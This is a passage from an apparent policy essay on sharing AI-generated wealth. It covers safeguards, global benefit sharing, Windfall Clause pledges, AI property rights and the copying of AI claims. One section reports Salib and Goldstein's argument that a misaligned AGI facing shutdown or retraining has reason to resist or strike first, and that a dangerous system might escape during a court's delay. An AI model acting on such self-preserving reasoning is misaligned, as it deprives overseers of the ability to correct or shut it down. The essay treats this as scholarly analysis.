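**Limits on concentrated power.** The other three safeguards depend on someone to enforce a judgment, keep the share register accurate or stop people from removing the locks. A country could require human consent for the use of force, split control of military AI between several bodies, and prevent any one company from supplying most of the government's systems. It could also require the AI systems that police and soldiers use to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Drago and Laine recommend making institutions more democratic as AI grows more powerful, which would increase the number of people whose agreement a leader needs.

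| Safeguard | What would defeat it | Early sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional entitlements | A government that ignores judges | Payments fall behind the cost of necessities, or officials miss court deadlines without penalty |
| Individually owned shares | Dilution, heavy taxes or seizure | Citizens' share of AI profits falls although they have not sold |
| Dispersed control of machines | Machines that run without the locks | Operators gain an emergency bypass, or most new machines have no lock |
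| Limits on concentrated power | A small group that can use force alone | Fewer people have to agree before the state can use force |

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. They think the intelligence curse will be taking hold once rich countries' budgets look more like those of resource states. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. But Norway's budget already looks somewhat like a resource state's, and its government still responds to voters. A country that deliberately taxed AI companies to fund a basic income would also show this change in its budget. We can judge from a government's sources of revenue how much it still needs its workers, so a shift towards AI revenue is a reason to check the signs in the table more closely. The last of them is the most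 urgent, because voters can reverse a cut in payments or a dilution of their shares only while they can still remove the government.

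## Deciding whether other countries and AI systems are included

Elections can protect the clerk's family only because its members vote. A garment worker in a poor country has no vote where the AI companies are, and most national schemes would pay that worker nothing. Alaska's dividend goes to Alaskans, Norway's fund pays for Norwegian services, and Sanders's fund would pay Americans. AI systems cannot vote anywhere. Anyone proposing a theory of allocation has to decide whether people in other countries or AI systems have a claim, and how large it is.

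### The end of catch-up growth

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes the most successful route to development, which much of East Asia took. A country starts by exporting simple goods made with cheap labour. The exports bring jobs, tax revenue, foreign currency and know-how, which help it move on to more complex products. Half a century ago, South Korea chose to industrialise even though advisers told it that its comparative advantage was in growing rice.

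AI threatens the first step. Suppose a garment worker earns $10 a day sewing 20 shirts, or 50 cents a shirt, and robots in a rich country can now sew one for 10 cents. Foreign buyers will no longer pay more than that, so the worker can earn at most $2 a day. If the worker's family needs $4 a day for imported food that has not become cheaper, the family goes hungry. The clerk and the driver face the same problem, but their government, unlike the garment worker's, can tax the companies that gain from replacing them.

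Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model to show how the world can get richer while such a country gets poorer. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α),

where K is capital, including skills, L is unskilled labour, and α is capital's share of income. Suppose an innovation raises α from 0.4 to 0.6 when there are two units of capital per worker. World output rises by 15%, but wages fall by 23%, and so does the income of a country that has only labour to sell. With ten units of capital per worker, the same innovation would raise output by 58% and wages by 6%. In the long run, people build more capital and wages recover, unless a shortage of land or minerals holds back growth.

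Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end catch-up growth. Poor countries now grow quickly by giving their workers better equipment and methods. If machines need no workers, countries' incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. A country with $200,000 of capital per person would remain about 20 times richer than one with $10,000, even if both grew quickly.

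Natural resources may help some countries, as oil helps the Gulf states attract data centres. But resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Trammell and Patel think that share of income could rise a great deal, though perhaps not for a long time.

The outlook for poor countries is less bleak if automation is only partial. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that these countries could use AI to advise farmers and improve health care, and could earn more from tourism and other services. They also warn that the services easiest to sell abroad, such as call centres, may be the easiest to automate.

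### Aid, access, global funds and taxes

Within one country, a government can tax the winners from a new technology and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system does this across borders. They would like supporters of a universal basic income to take "universal" literally and include everyone in the world.

Including people in other countries would shrink each person's share. At a 4% payout, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay $280 billion a year, or $824 to each American. Shared among 8 billion people, the same money comes to $35 each. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $400, or more than a dollar a day. A fund of this size could do a lot for the poorest people, but it could not give everyone an income to live on.

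*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares three things rich countries could share: money, access to AI systems, and the resources to build them.

The simplest way to share money is to tax AI profits at home and spend more on foreign aid. Aid agencies already exist, and recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most. The main obstacle is that donors may not pay. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that most current projects to develop AI in poorer countries provide assistance in phases rather than continuously. A family living on aid would be even less secure than one living on a basic income, because it would have no vote in the country that pays.

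Sharing access to AI costs donors less, since a company that has built a model can serve more users fairly cheaply. In January 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least 20% of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, or governments could subsidise access, as they do for vaccines. Some of this help may be unnecessary, because prices have been falling fast and many good models are free to download. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues for investing in the infrastructure people need to use AI.

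Interviews in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggest that people in poorer countries hope shared AI will let them skip stages of technological development and save their governments money. Interviewees in rich countries cared more about having an alternative to private AI laboratories. Access to AI would not replace lost wages, though, so the garment worker's children might have an excellent free tutor and still not have enough to eat.

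Wider access also makes misuse easier, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Sharing chips, data and expertise would give poorer countries more independence than sharing finished systems would. But chips are little use without engineers and electricity, and having more developers at the frontier could increase the pressure to cut corners on safety.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, emphasise that rivalry between the United States and China influences where AI's benefits go. Either country might offer cheap AI to win allies and customers, which makes sharing more likely. Either could also threaten to cut off a country that depends on its AI. Dennis and colleagues see a more constructive use for this leverage, which is to offer countries a share of the benefits in return for following international safety rules.

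A global fund could own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so it would pay most when AI was most profitable. Voluntary pledges such as a windfall clause could supply some of the money. Governments would have to agree on who contributes and how to divide the payments. If the 193 members of the United Nations split $280 billion equally, a country of 1.4 billion people would get about $1 per person, and a country of 100,000 would get about $14,500. Equal shares per person would avoid this disparity, but the fund would then have to choose between paying people directly, which governments may resent, and paying governments, which may keep the money. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes another version, which would set up special AI funds through the World Bank and regional banks and reduce the debts of countries that met development targets.

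Poorer countries could also raise money without relying on anyone's generosity. AI companies bill customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that each country tax the tokens its residents use. A company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centres, and a revenue threshold would exempt small local firms.

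However, this tax raises the least where people are poorest. If people in a country spend an average of $20 a year on AI, a 10% tax brings in $2 per person, and the company may pass the cost on to them. The tax also collects nothing from the robots that took over the garment worker's sewing, because they use their tokens abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz see a similar weakness in proposals to divide multinational companies' taxable profits between countries by sales alone. Taxing AI where people use it is probably the easiest option to adopt, but only aid or a global fund could move enough money to replace lost export wages.

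### Property rights for AI systems

The garment worker's claim is based on need. AI systems raise two separate questions: whether they should own what they earn, and whether they should also receive a share of what everyone else produces. There is a case for letting them own property even if they have no feelings.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect the first AGI systems to have goals that differ from people's. Under current law, such a system would be a company's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The system can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives both people and the system reason to strike first.

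Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs for one side, and the other side's are the same.

| This side's choice | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 50 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 80 | 0 |
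| Attack | 60 | 20 |

Without trade, attacking is better in both columns. Threatening to punish the AI system changes little, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising not to switch it off is not enough either, because the system cannot be sure that people will keep the promise as AI becomes more capable, and because the promise helps one side only at the other's expense.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. People might provide computing power in return for a cancer cure, and both sides would gain. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but not a contract between the two sides not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

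If trade is worth 30 to each side, each gets 80 by keeping the peace and 60 by attacking. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Peace would also break down if AI became powerful enough to gain 90 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that conflict could happen in many ways, but they expect people to have something to sell for longer than most critics assume. Even if AI were better at everything, it could specialise in its most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But in Restrepo's model, human work becomes a tiny part of the economy, though it keeps some value, so AI systems might lose little by ending the trade.

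*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources they need. It argues that they would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another. That argument works only while they need human institutions for protection, because AI systems that could set up their own courts would have less reason to respect ours.

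A common worry is that such rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts balance conflicting rights all the time, and that a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe and practical with AI rights as without them. Rights and shutdown are compatible in principle, since a court can dissolve a company that owns property. But a legal hearing takes time, which a dangerous system might use to escape.

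### Whether AI owners would outgrow human ones

AI systems that own property could also come to own most of it, as Mowshowitz warned, by earning higher returns than people do. They could save more too, since an AI system might need to spend very little on itself. Trammell and Patel note that AI may also be able to commit to a policy, such as never spending its savings, much more easily than people can.

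How quickly AI systems could come to own half of all capital depends mostly on returns. Suppose they start with 1%, and people's capital grows by 9% a year because they earn 10% and reinvest 90% of it. AI systems that also earn 10% but reinvest everything would need about 500 years to reach half. If their capital grew by 20% a year, it would take 48 years. People with equally good AI advisers might keep up for a long time, but only if those advisers worked for them and had access to the same investments.

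A yearly tax of about 9% on AI-owned capital would keep its share at 1% even in the faster case. But the tax might give AI systems a reason to resist the government, which would undermine the peace that property rights were meant to bring.

Denying AI systems the right to own property would not spread the wealth among the public. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out that by default, AI companies will own everything their systems earn. It compares this arrangement to unfree labour and argues that the arrangement would make economic growth harder to sustain. Who owns AI earnings therefore also affects how much wealth a few companies and their shareholders will hold.

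### Digital minds with stronger claims than people

To be entitled to a share of a public fund, an AI system would probably need moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. Owning what it earns would not be enough. Nobody knows whether any AI system has moral status. Researchers disagree about what consciousness requires, and many doubt that something without experiences could be well or badly off. A system's own reports are weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Goldstein and Salib also leave open whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally.

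If some AI systems have moral claims to resources, those claims could be very large. Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways this might happen in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). Huge numbers of digital minds might each benefit from a small amount of resources, or a single mind might benefit far more than any person could, or have a higher moral status. Suppose $1,000 could support either one person or 1,000 equally happy digital minds for a month. Someone who wanted to maximize total wellbeing would spend it all on the digital minds. They would also spend it on a single digital mind if that mind could get 1,000 times as much wellbeing from the money as the person could.

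*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two cases. The difference matters because limiting the number of copies would help only in the first.

The conclusion that people should get nothing depends on judging a distribution by the total wellbeing it produces. Someone who thinks every person has a right to a decent minimum can reject that conclusion, even if digital minds would benefit more from the money. Shulman and Bostrom also do not want people to give everything away. They warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that naively respecting those interests could be a disaster for humanity. They recommend planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create.

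AI systems could be owed a large share of the money even if we doubt that they have the same moral status as people. If we gave 72 billion AI systems a 10% chance of having that status and weighted their claims by that chance, they would count as 7.2 billion people. Equal shares would then give them 47% of the money, with 8 billion humans receiving the rest. The 10% is a guess that nobody can check, and an AI system's interests might have little to do with money.

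### The copying problem

Suppose a global fund has $10 trillion a year to distribute. If it divides the money equally among 8 billion people, each gets $1,250. If 72 billion copies of AI systems also become eligible, each of the 80 billion recipients gets $125, and the AI systems together receive $9 trillion.

If the payment were $125 a year and running an eligible copy cost $10, anyone who controlled the copies could make a yearly profit of $115 on each one. People would keep making more copies until there were a trillion recipients and the payment had fallen to $10. Nearly all the money would then go on running copies, whether or not they enjoyed their existence.

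Voting has the same weakness. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest denying the vote to systems that only serve a particular person, since those votes would duplicate that person's. The law could cap the combined vote share of systems with their own goals, or limit how many new ones anyone can make.

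Similar rules could protect a public fund. One option is a fixed endowment, which reserves a set share of the money for all AI systems together. Another is to limit copying. A third is to divide a claim among the copies whenever its holder is copied. The table applies each option to the $10 trillion.

| Rule | Each person gets | Each AI system gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 72 billion copies | $1,250 falls to $125 | $125 | Whoever makes the most copies controls the most money |
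| Fixed endowment: 10% for all AI systems | $1,125 | $14 | AI systems get far less than people even if they matter as much |
| Limit of 800 million AI systems | $1,136 | $1,136 | The economy loses the work of other copies, and every country has to enforce the limit |
| Divided claims: 8 million original systems, each becoming 9,000 | $1,249 | $0.14 | A copy may be unable to pay for its own computing, though it did not choose to exist |

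Dividing a claim among copies is the most direct remedy, because making copies then brings in no more money. But somebody has to decide which original systems get a claim, and a developer could change a copy slightly and register it as a new mind. Limiting copies is hard for much the same reason as taxing capital, because a country that ignored the limit would attract AI companies. The limit could instead apply only to how many systems receive payments, so the others could still work but would get nothing from the fund.

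A fixed endowment for AI systems protects people best while we are unsure about those systems' moral status. It limits what AI systems can claim, whether there are billions of copies or one mind that benefits enormously from money, and officials do not have to trace which system came from which. They would still have to count AI systems to divide the 10% among them, which is not straightforward when one model can hold a million conversations at once. A mistake in that count would leave people's share unchanged and affect only what AI systems received. If good evidence of moral status appeared later, voters could raise the 10%, though people would then be deciding how much of their own share to give to AI systems that had no vote.

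## Deciding what to settle before advanced AI and what to leave open

If a fund reserved 10% of its money for AI systems, voters could change that figure as they learned more. Other decisions, such as who should own the machines, are harder to revisit. If a country puts off that debate until a few people already own them, those people will have a large say in the answer. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, calls the general problem "the dilemma of regulating too early or waiting too long".

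### Reasons to decide early and reasons to wait

The best reason to decide early is that governments and employers still need workers such as clerks and drivers, who can use that leverage to win lasting rights. New institutions also take years to build. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) points out that the United States is the only one of 38 OECD countries without a value-added tax, a type of consumption tax. If Congress waited until automation cut into wage taxes, it would have to design a value-added tax while its revenue was falling. Governments that delay may also spend money they could have saved, as Alaska's legislators did with the state's first oil windfall before voters created the Permanent Fund.

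The first reason to wait is that some of the facts needed to decide are missing. For example, nobody can plan a budget around a land tax that might raise 79% of total income or only 7%. Goldstein and Salib add that nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the details of how societies would adapt to industry, such as the shift from jobs like coal miner to jobs like ultrasound technician.

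A richer society could also share more easily. Paying every American $12,000 a year would take about 14% of today's output, but only 1.4% if the economy were ten times larger. Growth alone, however, wouldn't give the owners of the machines a reason to pay. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the same abundance to argue for promising early to share. He suggests that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The average is the same, but gaining the last fifth matters much less than avoiding the risk of ending up with nothing. This argument works only before the AI race is over, because a country that has already won would give up a fifth of the pie without avoiding any risk.

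### Leaving the problem to later AI

Advanced AI might design better rules than people can. It could test thousands of tax formulas, look for loopholes, and learn from the first places to automate. But it would still need a way to decide when people agree on the facts but disagree about who should get the $4,800 a month saved on pay.

MacAskill would like AI systems to reason about ethics instead of following a fixed list of values. He argues that a slightly wrong method of reasoning may correct itself, whereas a slightly wrong moral view is more likely to persist. He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want models that make predictable and uncontroversial judgements.

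Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if a superintelligent AI reached conclusions that most people rejected. Society could force people to obey, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, which might persuade hardly anyone. This is a strong objection to letting the AI make the final decision. It is a weaker objection to taking the AI's advice, since people could check a proposed tax formula before adopting it. They would still have to decide beforehand who instructs the AI and who can reject its proposals. Otherwise the rules may come from a system aligned with the intent of one company's owners.

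### The Windfall Clause

Companies can make promises before governments act. One such promise is the Windfall Clause, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed and the Centre for the Governance of AI developed, according to the reference page *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests bands like those of an income tax, but based on a firm's profit as a share of world output. The middle column assumes a world economy of $120 trillion.

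| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Part of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm with a profit of $6 trillion would give away $971 billion, or about $121 for each person in the world. If ten firms made $600 billion each, they would give away only $48 billion in total, or $6 a person. The clause therefore insures against one firm earning an extreme profit, but it would do little for the clerk if several competing firms shared the gains.

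Firms might sign because the promise has a low expected cost while nobody knows which of them will win. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion. With those profits, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they estimate the total cost of signing at $649 million. Their inputs give about $1 billion, but that is only two and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The expected cost would be twenty times as high for a firm with a 20% chance of such profits, so the promise becomes harder to obtain as likely winners emerge.

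The low expected cost also makes the commitment easier to defend in court. American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts judge a commitment by how it looked when the directors made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a windfall clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. They accept that taxing windfall profits might be better overall, but a clause needs only the consent of individual firms, and it can send money abroad to people such as the garment worker.

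Enforcement is the main weakness. In a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike imagines spending $10 million to draft a clause that protects $10 trillion. The firm could afford to spend a million times as much on escaping the clause as anyone had spent on writing it. The most lopsided precedent he cites is the McLibel case, in which McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars against two campaigners who spent about £30,000, a ratio below a thousand to one. A commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once excellent lawyers have examined everything, the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge.

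*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, finds that a firm might do better by breaking its promise to share a windfall. If the firm broke it before the windfall arrived, a judge could dismiss the lost money as "remote speculation" and award little compensation. Suppose a firm expects to owe $488 billion, and breaking the promise would mean $5 billion in legal fees and a 30% chance of having to pay in full. Breaking it would then cost the firm $151 billion on average. The analysis recommends that the recipients give something in return, because English courts will not order a firm to keep a promise that is purely a gift. It also suggests promising shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to make a firm hand over something unique.

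### What became of the idea by 2026

No leading AI company appears to have signed the clause in its original form. The Future of Life Institute describes a related plan, the Windfall Trust, for a fund in which everyone on Earth would have a share. The trust now also works on policy tools for governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* warns that governments have no clear plan for handling large-scale economic disruption.

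In October 2026, AI companies preparing to sell shares on the stock market outlined new plans for sharing their wealth, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each rise builds on the last, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, for a total stake of 15%. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit.

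Like the Windfall Clause, this plan gives away more as the company succeeds, but it doesn't depend on an extreme profit. The promise is looser, though, because the board can decline to add shares, and Anthropic had not said by 21 October who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The fund is also a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that a non-profit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and publish its tax returns. The family could not count on receiving anything, and it is hard to see who could sue if the money never came.

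### Policies for mild, moderate and severe disruption

Governments can also decide now what they will do under different conditions. Anthropic's 2025 paper sorts nine policy ideas, mostly from outside economists, by the level of AI disruption to work that each one suits.

| Disruption | What happens | Examples of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Effects on jobs stay modest | Training grants, fewer corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for power plants and data centres |
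| Moderate | Many workers lose jobs or pay | Help for displaced workers, taxes on computing or AI-generated tokens |
| Severe | Job losses are dramatic and inequality worsens | Sovereign wealth funds, value-added taxes, a low tax on business wealth |

The mild policies are meant to be worth having in nearly all cases. For moderate disruption, one proposal would initially provide about $700 million a year for displaced workers, with funding rising or falling with the number of people AI displaced. At $1,730 a month each, the initial sum would support only about 34,000 families, so the proposal's reach would depend heavily on how quickly funding could grow.

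The policies in the severe row take the longest to set up. A government that waited for dramatic job losses before starting on a value-added tax would get the money years too late. It could instead pass the law and build the tax office early, and collect little or nothing until conditions required it.

### A trigger based on the labour share

The 2025 paper gives no numerical thresholds, and Anthropic's later policy page uses the unemployment rate. Unemployment is easy to understand, but it would miss the clerk and the driver if they kept their jobs at a fraction of their old pay. The labour share would reflect that loss. A hypothetical American law could use it as follows:

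- **Indicator:** the labour share in non-farm businesses, averaged over the latest four quarters. The share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026.
- **Threshold:** 50%.
- **Response:** every resident automatically receives $50 a month for each full percentage point below 50%. A consumption tax rises to pay for it, and both fall again if the labour share recovers.

At a labour share of 45%, each person would receive $250 a month, and the family of three $750. The payments would cost about $1 trillion a year, which a 5% tax on consumption could cover. The table shows how soon the labour share would reach different thresholds if it fell at its average pace since 1960, or at fifteen times that pace.

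| Threshold | Falling 0.2 points a year | Falling 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 5 years | 4 months |
| 50% | 15 years | 1 year |
| 45% | 40 years | 2 years and 8 months |

The trigger could start payments when it shouldn't. At the slower pace, payments would eventually begin even if AI had changed nothing. Errors in early data could also start them by mistake, as the second-quarter figure of 52.8% could have done with a 53% threshold before it was revised upward. Averaging four quarters reduces this risk, and small steps limit the damage, because a one-point error changes each payment by only $50 a month.

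It could also fail to go off when families need help. If 2% of workers each earned an average wage and lost 87% of it, as the clerk and the driver did, the labour share would fall by only about 0.9 points, too little to set it off, and these workers would get nothing. Averaging also causes delay. During a steady fall, a four-quarter average runs about four and a half months behind, long enough for the family to fall nearly $7,800 short.

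The government can recover a $50 overpayment through later taxes, but a family that loses its flat may not get it back. This is a reason to set the threshold fairly high and accept some false alarms. No national threshold can catch losses concentrated in a few occupations, so the law would also need insurance that pays workers when their own earnings collapse.

### How fast the effects will arrive

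Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being superintelligent agents.

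If they are right, governments will have more time to observe what happens and correct their policies, which strengthens the case for leaving details open. But the delays will vary between jobs. A self-driving van needs road rules, insurance and a factory to build it, while a firm can replace its payroll clerk by buying software. The extra time will help the family only if governments use it, and legislatures and tax offices are slow too. Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions need serious reform even if change is gradual.

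### Temporary commitments and the long reflection

MacAskill worries that AGI could enforce laws indefinitely, so he proposes explicitly temporary commitments, under which new laws and institutions would expire after a period such as 20 years unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation, which would bring the decision about renewal forward if AI caused decades of change in a few years.

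MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Countries founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks temporary terms would also suit AI rights and the use of resources in space, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

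He acknowledges that rivals could spend heavily to influence each renewal. That would be a serious flaw in an income guarantee. If the family's $1,730 a month expired in 20 years, the family would have to win the payment again after losing its bargaining power. A safer rule would require a review every 20 years but continue the payment unless a large majority voted to change it.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have also proposed a "long reflection", a period in which a society safe from catastrophe works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has written that it could be worth spending centuries on this. Goldstein and Salib object that the world would keep changing in the meantime. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before any radical change would have to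 block even ordinary growth. It might also have to ban AI development and space settlement. They add that if the long reflection only means debating values while life goes on, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries.

Goldstein and Salib prefer ordinary democratic correction. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the government; they do not need to know the best policy in advance. This works well for mistakes such as a payment that is too small or a tax that discourages investment. It fails if the mistake takes away people's ability to correct it, for instance by giving one leader control of automated police. Goldstein and Salib reply that permanent lock-in would require a single dominant institution, which elections and separated powers help to prevent. MacAskill also wants strong limits on anyone who might use AI to seize power. He disagrees with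 Goldstein and Salib about the long reflection, but both positions support protecting elections early and leaving most economic details open.

The table applies this approach to the other eight questions a theory must answer.

| Question | Decide early? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What stays scarce? | No | Prices will show it as automation spreads, and people can correct a wrong forecast |
| What counts as value? | Only basic floors | People can already agree that nobody should go hungry, while finer weights need evidence and debate |
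| Who earns by default? | Yes, for ownership rules | Firms give up shares more readily before they know they have won |
| What should people receive? | Yes, for a guaranteed minimum | Families need money as soon as pay collapses, but the mix of cash, services and capital can change |
| Who pays? | Yes, for the tax system, but not the rates | New taxes take years to set up, and nobody knows how much each will raise |
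| How should society allocate scarce goods? | Mostly no | Towns can try auctions or lotteries and replace the ones that fail, but votes must stay unsellable |
| What keeps the arrangement in force? | Yes, most urgently | People may be unable to win safeguards once governments no longer need them |
| Who is included? | Partly | Pledges to other countries are cheaper before anyone wins, and limits on copied claims must come before mass copying, but AI systems' moral status can stay open |
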